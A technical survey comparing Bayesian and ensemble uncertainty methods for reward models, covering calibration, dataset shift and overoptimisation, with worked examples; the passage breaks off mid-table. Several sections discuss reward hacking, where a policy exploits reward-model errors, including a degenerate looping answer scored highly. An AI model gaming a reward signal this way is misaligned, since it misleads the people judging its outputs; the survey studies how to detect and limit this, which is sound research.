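# Bayesian and ensemble reward predictors compared: calibration under dataset shift and the policies trained on them

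## Reward predictors, calibration and exploited errors

A reward predictor, or reward model, is a learned function that scores behaviour in place of a human or expert judge. It may take as input an episode (one recorded run of a robot or other controller) or a prompt and a language model's response, and it outputs a single number. Reward predictors are used because an expert can label a few hundred episodes in reasonable time, while a learning algorithm may need scores for hundreds of thousands. The policy is the system that is trained or selected using these scores. For language models, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

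A reward predictor fitted to few labels is wrong on some inputs. A policy trained to maximise the predicted score tends to settle on behaviour that the predictor overestimates, so bad behaviour can score highly. One remedy is to estimate the uncertainty of each predicted score, so that the policy can avoid behaviour whose score is high but uncertain.

### Fitting a predictor to labels

With scored episodes the fitting is ordinary regression: the training procedure adjusts the predictor's parameters until the squared differences between predicted and given scores are small. Most work on language models uses comparisons instead. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and some further assumption has to connect these choices to scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

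P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding a hundred points to every reward doesn't change it.

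Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable by minimising the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of −log p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the annotator's choice. NLL is also used to test the predictor on comparisons kept out of training. The loss is 0.11 when the predictor gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 at 0.1, so a few confident mistakes can spoil an otherwise good average. For regression predictors that output a mean and a spread, the equivalent loss is large when the given score lies many spreads away from the mean.

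### Putting the scores to use

Once fitted, the predictor can score episodes that nobody has labelled, and an engineer can rank candidate policies by their average predicted reward. For language models the simplest use is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the predictor scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The policy's own weights stay as they were, but the responses that reach the user now follow a different distribution. The customary measure of that difference is the KL divergence from the original policy, for which there is a formula:

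KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 1 the formula gives zero. The largest n tried in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was 12,500, which gives 9.4 − 1.0, or about 8.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples. Generating and scoring 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts took Coste and colleagues about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Strictly, the formula is an upper bound. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, credit this correction to later work by Beirami and colleagues, but the studies still use the formula.

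The main alternative is to train the policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy's weights in many small steps, each towards responses with higher reward. Engineers usually add a KL penalty, so that the reward in training becomes

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

for a prompt x and response y, where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy it started from, and β sets the price. A response loses reward to the extent that training has made it more probable than it was at the start. Distances from the two methods do not compare well. PPO runs in the experiments of Coste and colleagues often travelled many times further than the 8.4 nats of best-of-n, without anything like a proportionate gain in quality.

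### Uncertainty, calibration and accuracy

Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too few labels, and more labels remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the labels themselves. This noise is substantial, since human annotators typically agree with one another on only 60 to 75 per cent of comparisons, according to figures collected by Coste and colleagues.

Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are easy to mix up because they can produce the same probability. Suppose two predictors trained separately on the same labels both output 0.5 for a pair of poems, but for a pair of legal memos one outputs 0.9 and the other 0.1. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so the variance of a yes-or-no label is 0.25. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for language reward models from ETH Zurich, describes the standard way to split this total. The variance of the predictors' probabilities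 is the epistemic part, and the average of p(1 − p) is the aleatoric part. The poems have 0 epistemic and 0.25 aleatoric variance, and the memos have 0.16 and 0.09. More labels would help with the memos but not the poems. The Bradley–Terry model treats the reward as a fixed function and only the annotator's choice as random, so any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. Some researchers drop that assumption and allow the reward to be noisy as well.

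A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, however it produces them. If it gives its favoured response a probability of 0.8 in each of 100 comparisons, it should be right in about 80 of them. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a predictor is from this. Predictions are grouped into bins by confidence, and the ECE is the average gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct predictions, weighted by bin size. Suppose that 60 of 100 comparisons fall in a bin with average confidence 0.9, and 45 of them are correct (0.75), while the other 40 have average confidence 0.6, and 26 are correct (0.65). The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. For scored episodes, the corresponding check is whether, for example, the 90 per cent intervals contain 90 per cent of the scores.

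A predictor can have a low ECE and still be useless. One that outputs 0.5 for every pair has no calibration error but cannot rank anything. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, is therefore measured separately. So is whether the uncertainty is higher where the predictor is wrong, which matters more than either ECE or accuracy for a policy that has to avoid errors. Suppose two predictors are each tested on 100 pairs. Predictor A gives the response it picks a probability of 0.7 every time and is right 70 times. Predictor B gives 0.9 on half the pairs, where it is right 45 times, and 0.5 on the other half, where it is right 25 times. Both have an accuracy of 70 per cent and an ECE of zero. But A's probabilities don't show which pairs it got wrong, while 25 of B's 30 errors are in the half where it gave 0.5. NLL differs between the two (0.61 for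 A, 0.51 for B), which is a reason to report it beside ECE.

*RewardUQ* measures this property directly on the rewards. It puts an interval around each response's predicted reward and counts a comparison as confident if the two intervals do not overlap. The main concern is the share of all comparisons that are confident but wrong, because the uncertainty gives no warning of these errors.

### Three kinds of dataset shift

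All these quantities depend on the test data. Dataset shift, a difference between the training data and the data the predictor is used on, comes in several forms, and a predictor can perform well under one and poorly under another.

The mildest dataset shift is a change of task or prompt. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained predictors on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. In a change of behaviour, the prompts stay the same but a different policy writes the responses. To create this shift, Lin and colleagues had a newer language model answer the prompts of an existing preference dataset.

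LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, separated the two effects by translating either the prompts or the responses of an English summarisation dataset into French, Spanish and German. They tested a single reward model:

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
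| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses did far more damage than unfamiliar prompts. Translating the prompts lowered accuracy slightly but improved calibration. When LeVine and colleagues scrambled a few words in the responses, the model became overconfident because its accuracy dropped faster than its confidence. Under heavy scrambling, confidence collapsed too, and the ECE ended up lower than on clean text. They concede that the original labels may no longer hold for text so garbled. Still, the greater danger in their experiment came from lightly scrambled responses, which were similar enough to the training data to get confident scores.

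The third and hardest kind of shift comes from optimising a policy against the predictor itself. A new set of prompts or another team's language model is unrelated to the predictor's mistakes, so both overestimates and underestimates occur. Optimisation, however, selects for high predicted scores, and an overestimate raises the score just as real quality does. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) observes that best-of-n has this problem whenever the predictor is accurate only on typical samples from the policy, because the highest-scoring sample out of thousands is not typical. Fitting existing labels well is therefore not enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states, in its discussion of reward hacking (the exploitation of reward errors), that the predictor must be reliable in the parts of the output space that optimisation will favour.

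A small calculation shows how selection turns harmless errors into a bias. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a predicted reward that equals the true reward plus independent noise with an average of zero, both normally distributed. Among responses with a given predicted reward, the true reward exceeds its average by only a fraction of the predicted excess, and that fraction is

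Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

Half of every apparent gain is real if the noise has the same variance as the true reward, and a quarter is real if the noise has three times that variance. Although the predictor is right on average over all responses, it overestimates the responses selected for high predicted reward.

In this simple model, however, the true reward keeps rising with the predicted one, only more slowly. The model therefore doesn't explain an actual decline, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the predictor's failure outside its training data. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the labelled set, and a predictor that has learned to reward length will keep rewarding it long after extra length has stopped helping.

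### Overoptimisation and the gold-reward experiment

Overoptimisation is when the predicted reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Yang and colleagues print a response from a heavily overoptimised policy. The policy was asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, and its answer degenerated into a loop about ensuring integrity, compliance and quality. The reward predictor scored the answer at 7.1, while a much larger reward model that stood in for human judgement scored it at −0.9.

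Measuring such a decline properly requires true rewards for an enormous number of responses, which would be too expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of people. With it they labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller predictors, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimised a policy against a small predictor, by best-of-n or by PPO, and scored the resulting responses with the gold model. This let them measure both predicted reward and gold reward at every distance from the starting policy.

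The gold reward rose and then fell as d, the square root of the KL divergence, increased. The best-of-n results followed R = d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β), and the PPO results followed R = d(α − β log d). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a fit made after the fact. Larger predictors had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold reward fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, predictors of every size did little better than chance. A KL penalty in PPO had much the same effect as stopping early, because it kept the policy at a smaller d without raising the gold reward available there, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

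Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and predictors of 0.6 to 4 billion. They argue, from theory and experiment, that the gain attainable with M labelled comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of K grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Once K exceeds a value on the order of log M, further optimisation brings no gain and risks a loss. Adding labels raises this limit slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only doubles log M, from 6.4 to 12.6. The experiments clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but for the smallest predictor they hardly distinguish √log M from log M. Aouad and colleagues also chose the best n using the gold reward, which is available only in a synthetic experiment.

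The gold-reward design is limited because the gold model is still a reward model, and the small predictors may resemble it more than they would resemble people. The design also can't detect any gap between the gold model's scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues used noiseless labels, a simplification that Coste and colleagues addressed in an open-source version by flipping a quarter of the labels. Still, the design lets researchers change the predictor's uncertainty, hold everything else fixed and measure the effect on the policy.

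Better calibration may not improve the policy. After their experiments, Gao and colleagues recalibrated their predictors by multiplying the scores by a constant. They note that this cannot affect best-of-n, because it changes the ECE but not the order of the responses. Uncertainty can change which response is chosen only if it differs between responses and enters the score, for example as r − λu, where u is the uncertainty and λ sets the size of the deduction. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) treats several such rules as forms of one principle, pessimism. These rules depend on u, which Gaussian processes, Laplace approximations, variational networks, dropout and ensembles each compute differently. *RewardUQ* compares some of these methods on accuracy and calibration but deliberately leaves out policy training, so it does not test whether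 uncertainty estimates that do better on those measures produce better policies.

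## How each kind of predictor estimates its own uncertainty

A rule such as r − λu needs an uncertainty u for every score, but an ordinary trained network outputs only r. Bayesian methods obtain u by considering many settings of the weights instead of one. The designer chooses a prior, which specifies how plausible each setting is before any labels arrive. The labels then make some settings more plausible and others less so, which gives the posterior. For a given episode, u is small if the settings that remain plausible predict similar rewards and large if their predictions differ widely.

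A computer can work out the posterior over the weights exactly for a linear predictor but not for a neural network. Laplace approximations, variational networks and dropout instead approximate it with less computation. Ensembles come from a different tradition in statistics, but a handful of separately trained networks can be used in the same way as a set of plausible weight settings.

### An example with an exact answer

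Suppose an expert has scored ten episodes of a robot arm's movement. Each episode has two features, the arm's speed z₁ and height z₂, measured relative to their averages. All ten episodes have features (1, 0), meaning above-average speed at average height, and the label 2.2. The predictor is linear, r = θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂. Each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label noise also has variance 1.

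Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard result for this model. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior is a normal distribution with

covariance = (XᵀX/σ² + I/τ²)⁻¹ and mean = covariance × Xᵀy/σ²

Here X has one row of features per episode, y holds the labels, σ² is the noise variance and τ² is the prior variance. In the example, the matrix to invert is diagonal, with entries 11 and 1, so the weights have variances of 1/11 and 1. Their mean is (2, 0) because the prior pulls the first weight down from 2.2.

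The reward of an episode with features z has standard deviation √(zᵀ × covariance × z). This is 0.30 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1). The labels contain no information about the second episode, which has a high arm and ordinary speed. Both figures measure only epistemic uncertainty and exclude the noise in a new label. The covariance does not depend on the labels y, so ten contradictory scores would still give a standard deviation of 0.30 at (1, 0) unless the designer also raised σ².

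### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process treats the rewards of all possible episodes as jointly normal. In place of weights it has a kernel k(z, z′), a function that fixes how strongly the rewards of two episodes vary together. Training consists of storing the labelled episodes and perhaps tuning a few kernel settings. At test time the computer compares the new episode with every stored one:

u²(z) = k(z, z) − k_zᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k_z

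K contains the kernel values between labelled episodes, and k_z contains those between the new episode and the labelled ones. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction in variance from the labels. With the kernel zᵀz′, the formula reproduces the linear example exactly.

The usual choice is a stationary kernel, which depends only on the difference between two inputs, such as exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2). At (1, 0) this kernel also gives a reward of 2 and an uncertainty of 0.30. At (0, 1) the uncertainty is 0.94, slightly below the prior value of 1, because the labelled episodes are close enough to provide a little information. At (5, 0), where the arm moves five times as fast as any in the recordings, the kernel values are almost zero, so the reward returns to the prior mean of 0 and the uncertainty to the prior value of 1.

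The linear predictor, by contrast, gives (5, 0) a reward of 10 and an uncertainty of only 1.5. Along the speed axis, reward and uncertainty grow in the same proportion, so the penalised score at speed c is c(2 − 0.30λ), and a policy can keep raising its score by going faster unless λ exceeds about 6.6. With a stationary kernel, the predicted reward far from the data returns to the prior mean instead of continuing to grow. How well this protects a policy depends on the value of that mean. If the prior mean is 0 and every familiar behaviour scores about −3, an unknown behaviour scores 0 − λ, which at λ = 1 is higher than all the familiar ones.

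Learning from comparisons complicates the calculation because the posterior is no longer normal. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution at the posterior's peak. Bıyık and colleagues mention expectation propagation as a more accurate but slower alternative. The variance is still a prior term minus a reduction that vanishes as the kernel values go to zero. Each comparison involves two episodes, so N comparisons produce a 2N-by-2N matrix, and the time to invert it grows roughly with the cube of N. The method also assumes few features. The paper's robot mini-golf task has two, the speed and angle of the shot, whereas a language model represents a response with thousands of numbers.

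### Laplace approximations

For a Laplace approximation, an engineer trains a single predictor as usual, then measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. The labels determine a weight closely if a small change to it makes them much less probable, and loosely if the loss hardly changes. The approximate posterior is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights with covariance H⁻¹, where H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the loss, including the prior's contribution.

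In the example, moving the first weight by δ raises the loss by 11δ²/2, and moving the second by δ raises it by δ²/2. The loss is quadratic, so the approximation is exact and again gives 0.30 and 1.

For language models the simplest version uses the network's last internal representation of a prompt and response, its embedding, as the feature vector z. The network stays frozen, and training fits only a linear head, which multiplies z by a vector of weights. The uncertainty is then

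u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λ₀I

The sum runs over the comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ belong to the preferred and the rejected response, and λ₀ is the strength of the prior. The weight w equals p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice, so w is at most 0.25. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work and leaves w out because w changes with every update of the head, which would mean recalculating the whole sum each time. Without w, each comparison counts at least four times as much as it should, which makes u too small. The simplified u also depends only on which responses annotators compared, not on which ones they preferred.

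A linear head cannot change the features. Yang and colleagues apply the same idea deeper in the network, to low-rank adapters (LoRA). LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, which are the only parts that training adjusts. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 16, this means 131,072 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Yang and colleagues replace the network by its linear approximation around the trained adapter weights, which gives

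u² = gᵀΣg

where g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights and Σ is their approximate posterior covariance. For a linear head g is simply z, so this is the same formula again. They choose the linearised form because earlier work found that it usually predicts better than drawing random weights from the Gaussian.

This uncertainty can be added to a finished reward model without changing its predicted rewards. It requires an extra pass over the training data to compute the curvature, and a gradient for every response at test time. Storage is a harder problem. A full covariance for the 131,072 weights of that one adapter would have 17 billion entries, so practical versions have to simplify it. Far from the labeled data, u grows with the gradient and does not level off at a prior value, so the problem with (5, 0) remains.

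Yang and colleagues also combine Laplace approximations with ensembles. They treat the members' errors as independent, so averaging five members that each have an uncertainty of 1 gives an uncertainty of 0.45. This assumption is doubtful when all members are trained on the same labels. In the robot example, five copies of the exact predictor would give a combined uncertainty of 0.45 at (0, 1), although none of them has any information about height.

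### Mean-field variational networks

A variational method searches a simple family of distributions over the weights for the one closest to the posterior in KL divergence. In the mean-field version, each weight has an independent normal distribution. Training adjusts a mean and a variance for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters. At test time, the predictor draws several sets of weights, runs the network with each, and uses the standard deviation of the predicted rewards as its uncertainty estimate.

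In the original example, the weights are independent in the exact posterior, so the mean-field answer is exact. Suppose instead that all ten labelled episodes have features (1, 1), both fast and high. The labels then determine the sum of the two weights but not how it divides between them. The weights (1, 1) and (3, −1) both predict 2 for the labelled episodes, but for a fast, low episode at (1, −1), the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 4. In the exact posterior, a higher first weight goes with a lower second weight, and the mean-field family cannot represent this dependence.

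The inverse covariance (the precision matrix) now has 11 on its diagonal and 10 elsewhere. According to *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (2023), the best independent Gaussian gives each weight a variance equal to the reciprocal of its diagonal entry, here 1/11. This is the variance a weight would have if the other weight were known (*Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, 2024). The true variance of each weight is 11/21, nearly six times larger.

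| Episode | Exact standard deviation | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), like the labelled ones | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| (1, −1), never seen | 1.41 | 0.43 |

The mean-field predictor overestimates its uncertainty about the familiar episode and greatly underestimates it about the new one, so its estimates don't distinguish the two. *Beyond prediction* (2015) shows that the mean-field variance of a single weight is correct only if that weight is uncorrelated with all the others, and is otherwise too small. Laplace approximations also lose the correlations between weights when engineers keep only the diagonal of H to save memory, as *LR-GLM* (2019) illustrates with two weights.

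This failure is serious for reward predictors because optimisation often separates features that occurred together in the labelled set. For example, a policy that pads its answers produces length without the quality that accompanied it in that set, and the mean-field uncertainty is too small for these answers.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off each unit of a network with a fixed probability during training, to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at test time, runs the network many times, and uses the spread of the outputs as u. It needs only one trained network. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) uses dropout only in the last layer of its reward networks, so the runs can share the rest of the computation. *RewardUQ* applies 20 random dropout masks just before a language model's output layer.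 The model has no reward head, so its reward comes from how much more probable fine-tuning has made the response.

In the robot example, suppose dropout at a rate of 0.1 acts on the fitted weights (2, 0). Dropout divides each surviving weight by 0.9 to keep the average unchanged, so the reward at (1, 0) is 2.22 in 90% of runs and 0 in the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.67. At (0, 1) the reward is always 0 because the second weight is 0, so the standard deviation is 0. The exact standard deviations were 0.30 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1), so dropout reverses their order.

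The cause is visible in the formula for a linear head with dropout rate q:

u² = q/(1 − q) × Σ (θᵢzᵢ)²

The uncertainty estimate u depends on how much each weight contributes to the score, not on how many labels support that weight. Since u is always a third of the reward along the speed axis, r − λu equals r(1 − λ/3). A penalty with λ below 3 therefore shrinks all the scores by the same factor and, like Gao and colleagues' recalibration, cannot change which response best-of-n selects. With many weights, the ratio of u to the reward varies between responses, so the penalty can change the ranking, though not necessarily in favour of familiar responses.

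Osband and colleagues prove a related lemma for any network: duplicating every training example leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. They call the lemma somewhat contrived, but the effect appears in the example. When the number of labelled episodes rises from ten to a thousand, the exact uncertainty at (1, 0) falls from 0.30 to 0.03, while the dropout value stays around 0.7. Tuning the dropout rate on the data helps, but there is no guarantee of how close the result comes to the true posterior.

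Researchers disagree about whether dropout is Bayesian. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed the method in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) and derived it as approximate inference in a deep Gaussian process, which is a stack of Gaussian processes. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) argues that the resulting distribution fits the original model poorly and is essentially non-Bayesian. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that dropout squeezed its uncertainty estimates into a narrow range. Such estimates might still identify the most uncertain input, but a reward penalty also requires u to have the right magnitude.

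### Gaps between groups of labels

A policy's new behaviour often lies between kinds of behaviour already in the training data. For example, an expert may have scored slow, careful episodes and fast, rough ones, and the policy may settle on something in between. The predictor's uncertainty should be higher there than for either kind of scored episode. Neural networks can represent this rise, but linear models cannot, because even their exact variance never peaks between two data points.

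Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLU), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through. They prove that under mean-field distributions, on certain lines such as those through the origin, the variance at a point between two others cannot exceed the sum of the variances at those two if the point is closer to the origin than both. If u is 0.1 at both ends, it can be at most 0.14 at such a point. With dropout on the hidden units, the variance is convex along every line, so u cannot exceed 0.1 anywhere in between. These limits arise because both methods make the output weights independent, so the variance those weights contribute is a sum of terms that each curve upwards. Such a sum cannot have a hump in the middle, whereas correlated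 weights would add negative terms.

A better training procedure cannot remove these limits, because they apply to every distribution in the family. To check whether the network itself might be responsible, Foong and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples from the true posterior, on two clusters of data. The sampled posterior was much less certain in the gap between the clusters than near them, while the mean-field and dropout approximations were equally confident in both places.

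Foong and colleagues prove that with two or more hidden layers, some mean-field or dropout distribution can come arbitrarily close to any continuous mean and variance function. But in their experiments with deeper networks, training often fails to find such a distribution, and similar gaps in the uncertainty remain. If dropout also acts on the inputs, the theoretical result fails, and the variance cannot be small at two points whose predicted values differ greatly. Such a predictor could not assign low uncertainty to both a very good and a very bad response.

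*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that the linearised Laplace approximation estimated uncertainty between clusters of data much better than mean-field networks did, although it is harder to scale. The Laplace networks used smooth tanh units because ReLU units caused problems with the linearisation, so the comparison was not entirely like for like.

### Ensembles

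An ensemble consists of K predictors trained separately, and u is the standard deviation of their K rewards. The members need some source of difference:

- Different random seeds change the starting weights and the order of the training data. Shin and colleagues found this sufficient for a diverse set of reward networks.
- Bootstrapping gives each member its own sample of the labels, drawn with replacement.
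- Small heads share one frozen language model, so extra members cost little. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each a small network with two layers of 128 units.
- Low-rank adapters let each member change the internal features as well. *RewardUQ* trains eight of them and, because of the cost, uses language models of up to 4 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for the heads.

Training and scoring with a full ensemble of K models takes K times as much compute as with a single model. Small ensembles also give only a rough estimate of the uncertainty u. If the members' predicted rewards are normally distributed, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a third with five members and about a sixth with 20.

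In the robot example, suppose each member starts with weights drawn from the prior and learns by gradient descent. The labelled episodes all have a height of 0, so the gradient for the second weight is always 0 and that weight keeps its initial value. At (0, 1) the members disagree with a standard deviation of 1, which is the correct value. At (1, 0) they all fit the label 2.2 exactly, so their disagreement is 0 instead of 0.30. Their disagreement is also 0 at (5, 0), where they all predict a reward of 11.

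Weight decay, a common training option that pulls all weights towards zero, removes even the useful disagreement. Every member's second weight shrinks to 0, so the ensemble gives (0, 1) a reward of 0 with no uncertainty. Bootstrapping does not help at (0, 1), because no resampled dataset would contain an episode with a different height. It would restore roughly the right spread at (1, 0) if the labels varied around 2.2.

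Osband and colleagues prove that two changes together correct both values in a linear model. Each member trains on labels with fresh random noise added, and a penalty pulls its weights towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero. The trained members are then exact samples from the posterior, with spreads of 0.30 and 1 in the example. With the penalty but no noise, the spread at (1, 0) would be only 0.09. *RewardUQ* replaces ordinary weight decay with a penalty that pulls its ensembles' weights towards their random starting values, but doesn't add noise to the labels.

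The proof does not extend to ensembles of deep networks, whose members can make the same predictions on unfamiliar inputs because they generalise alike. For instance, an ensemble trained only on zero rewards may predict zero everywhere. Osband and colleagues therefore prefer to add to each member a random network that stays fixed during training. The trainable part learns to cancel the fixed network's output at the labelled inputs, and elsewhere the random networks keep the members' predictions different. In a test where an agent had to find the one rewarding sequence among exponentially many, ensembles of 20 with these fixed networks solved much larger problems than plain ensembles, while regularising members towards their random starting weights brought little or no benefit. The test measured exploration, which benefits from varied predictions, so it does not show that a pessimistic policy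 would gain as much.

### Centring the scores

Disagreement among ensemble members indicates uncertainty only if the members use the same scale. Members trained on scored episodes do, because the scores fix the level of the reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, adding any constant to a member's rewards leaves its loss unchanged. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that for language models this constant can differ for every prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt.

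Suppose three members score two responses to one prompt:

| | Response A | Response B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 11 | 9 | 2 |

Every member scores A higher by 2, but their scores for A have a standard deviation of 5. A penalty based on that standard deviation would reflect only the arbitrary constants. Taking the lowest score for each response, another common form of pessimism, would always use member 1's score.

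Eisenstein and colleagues address this by adding a small penalty on (r⁺ + r⁻)², the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair. The penalty pushes each pair's scores to be centered on zero, so all three rows in the example become 1 and −1. *RewardUQ* includes the same term and calls it crucial but often overlooked. The penalty applies only to training prompts, so the ensemble members' reward levels may still diverge on new ones. Subtracting each member's score for a reference response to the same prompt removes the constant exactly, as does measuring disagreement about A − B directly.

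Gaussian processes and linear heads need a similar correction. Bıyık and colleagues fix the reward at 0 for one arbitrary reference point, which is enough because all their comparisons share the same additive constant. In a linear head, only the differences z⁺ − z⁻ enter H, so a feature that never differs within a pair keeps its full prior variance. That variance raises u for single responses but doesn't affect which of the two is better. The uncertainty of the difference between two responses excludes this variance.

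### What fixed features cannot show

Suppose a new recording shows the arm moving fast at average height while it scrapes the table. Its features are (1, 0), the same as those of the ten labelled episodes, because they measure speed and height but not scraping. The exact posterior gives it a reward of 2 and an uncertainty of 0.30. More labels for clean episodes make this overconfidence worse, and after a thousand of them the uncertainty about the damaging episode is 0.03.

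Every method that works on fixed features z computes both reward and uncertainty from z, so two episodes with the same z receive the same values from a Gaussian process, a Laplace approximation or an ensemble of any size. Likewise, if a frozen language model gives an invented citation and a real one nearly the same embedding, no head on that model can flag the invented one. Eisenstein and colleagues point out more generally that uncertainty calculated this way accounts for the limited number of labels but not for the pretrained representation. These methods therefore depend heavily on the quality of the embedding, and *RewardUQ* found that they benefit from a language model already tuned to predict rewards.

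Ensembles of adapters or fully fine-tuned models can learn to represent a property that the pretrained model does not, if doing so helps predict the labels. Otherwise, all the members may fail to represent it, since they usually start from the same pretrained model and can share its errors.

### The families compared

The last column gives u at (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the robot example, where the exact values for the linear model are 0.30 and 1.

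| Family | Training | Source of u at test time | Main cost | Far from the labels | u in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, stationary kernel | Stores the labels and tunes the kernel | Prior variance minus the reduction from nearby labels | A matrix that grows with the number of labels | Returns to the prior variance | 0.30 and 0.94 |
| Laplace, linear head | One head on frozen features | √(zᵀH⁻¹z) | One matrix inversion | Grows with the features, as the reward does | 0.30 and 1 |
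| Laplace, low-rank adapters | One adapted model | √(gᵀΣg) | Curvature of the adapter weights and a gradient per response | Grows with the gradient | 0.30 and 1 |
| Mean-field network | A mean and a variance per weight | Spread over sampled weights | Twice the parameters and several runs | Too small where familiar features separate (0.43 instead of 1.41) | 0.30 and 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network with dropout | Spread over random masks | Several runs, or only several runs of the last layer | Depends on the contributions to the score, not on the labels | 0.67 and 0 |
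| Ensemble that keeps its random starting weights | K networks, adapters or heads | Spread over members | K times the training, less with small heads | Large only where members extrapolate differently | 0 and 1 |
| Ensemble with weight decay | As above | As above | As above | Can vanish | 0 and 0 |
| Ensemble with noisy labels and a pull to random prior weights | As above | As above | As above | Matches the exact posterior in linear models | 0.30 and 1 |

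## Calibration under dataset shift in general prediction benchmarks

The broadest comparisons of Bayesian and ensemble methods use ordinary prediction tasks, such as recognising objects in photographs or predicting how the body absorbs a drug. Researchers who build reward predictors took the methods from this work, along with the expectation that ensembles perform best on unfamiliar data.

Much of what these benchmarks show also applies to reward predictors, which are networks fitted to labels and whose inputs change with a new policy much as photographs change with a new camera. But the benchmarks have no optimiser that selects for the predictor's errors, so rare errors hardly affect the results. Suppose a reward predictor wildly overestimates one response in a thousand. In a benchmark, these errors can change the ECE by only about 0.001. But if the overestimates are higher than the scores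 of all good responses, best-of-n with n = 1,000 returns an overestimated response for 63 per cent of prompts.

### Photographs, text and advertisements

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared seven methods on image, text and advertising data. The main image tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. They trained networks on clean images and tested them on 80 distorted versions of each test set, made with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each.

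Ovadia and colleagues used a single network as the baseline. They also tested temperature scaling, which divides that network's raw outputs by one constant tuned on clean held-out images. Gao and colleagues applied the same operation to their reward predictors. The other methods were Monte Carlo dropout, a mean-field variational network, last-layer versions of both, and an ensemble of ten networks. Ovadia and colleagues did not test a Laplace approximation.

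The table gives the ECE on CIFAR-10 at the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the distorted versions.

| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
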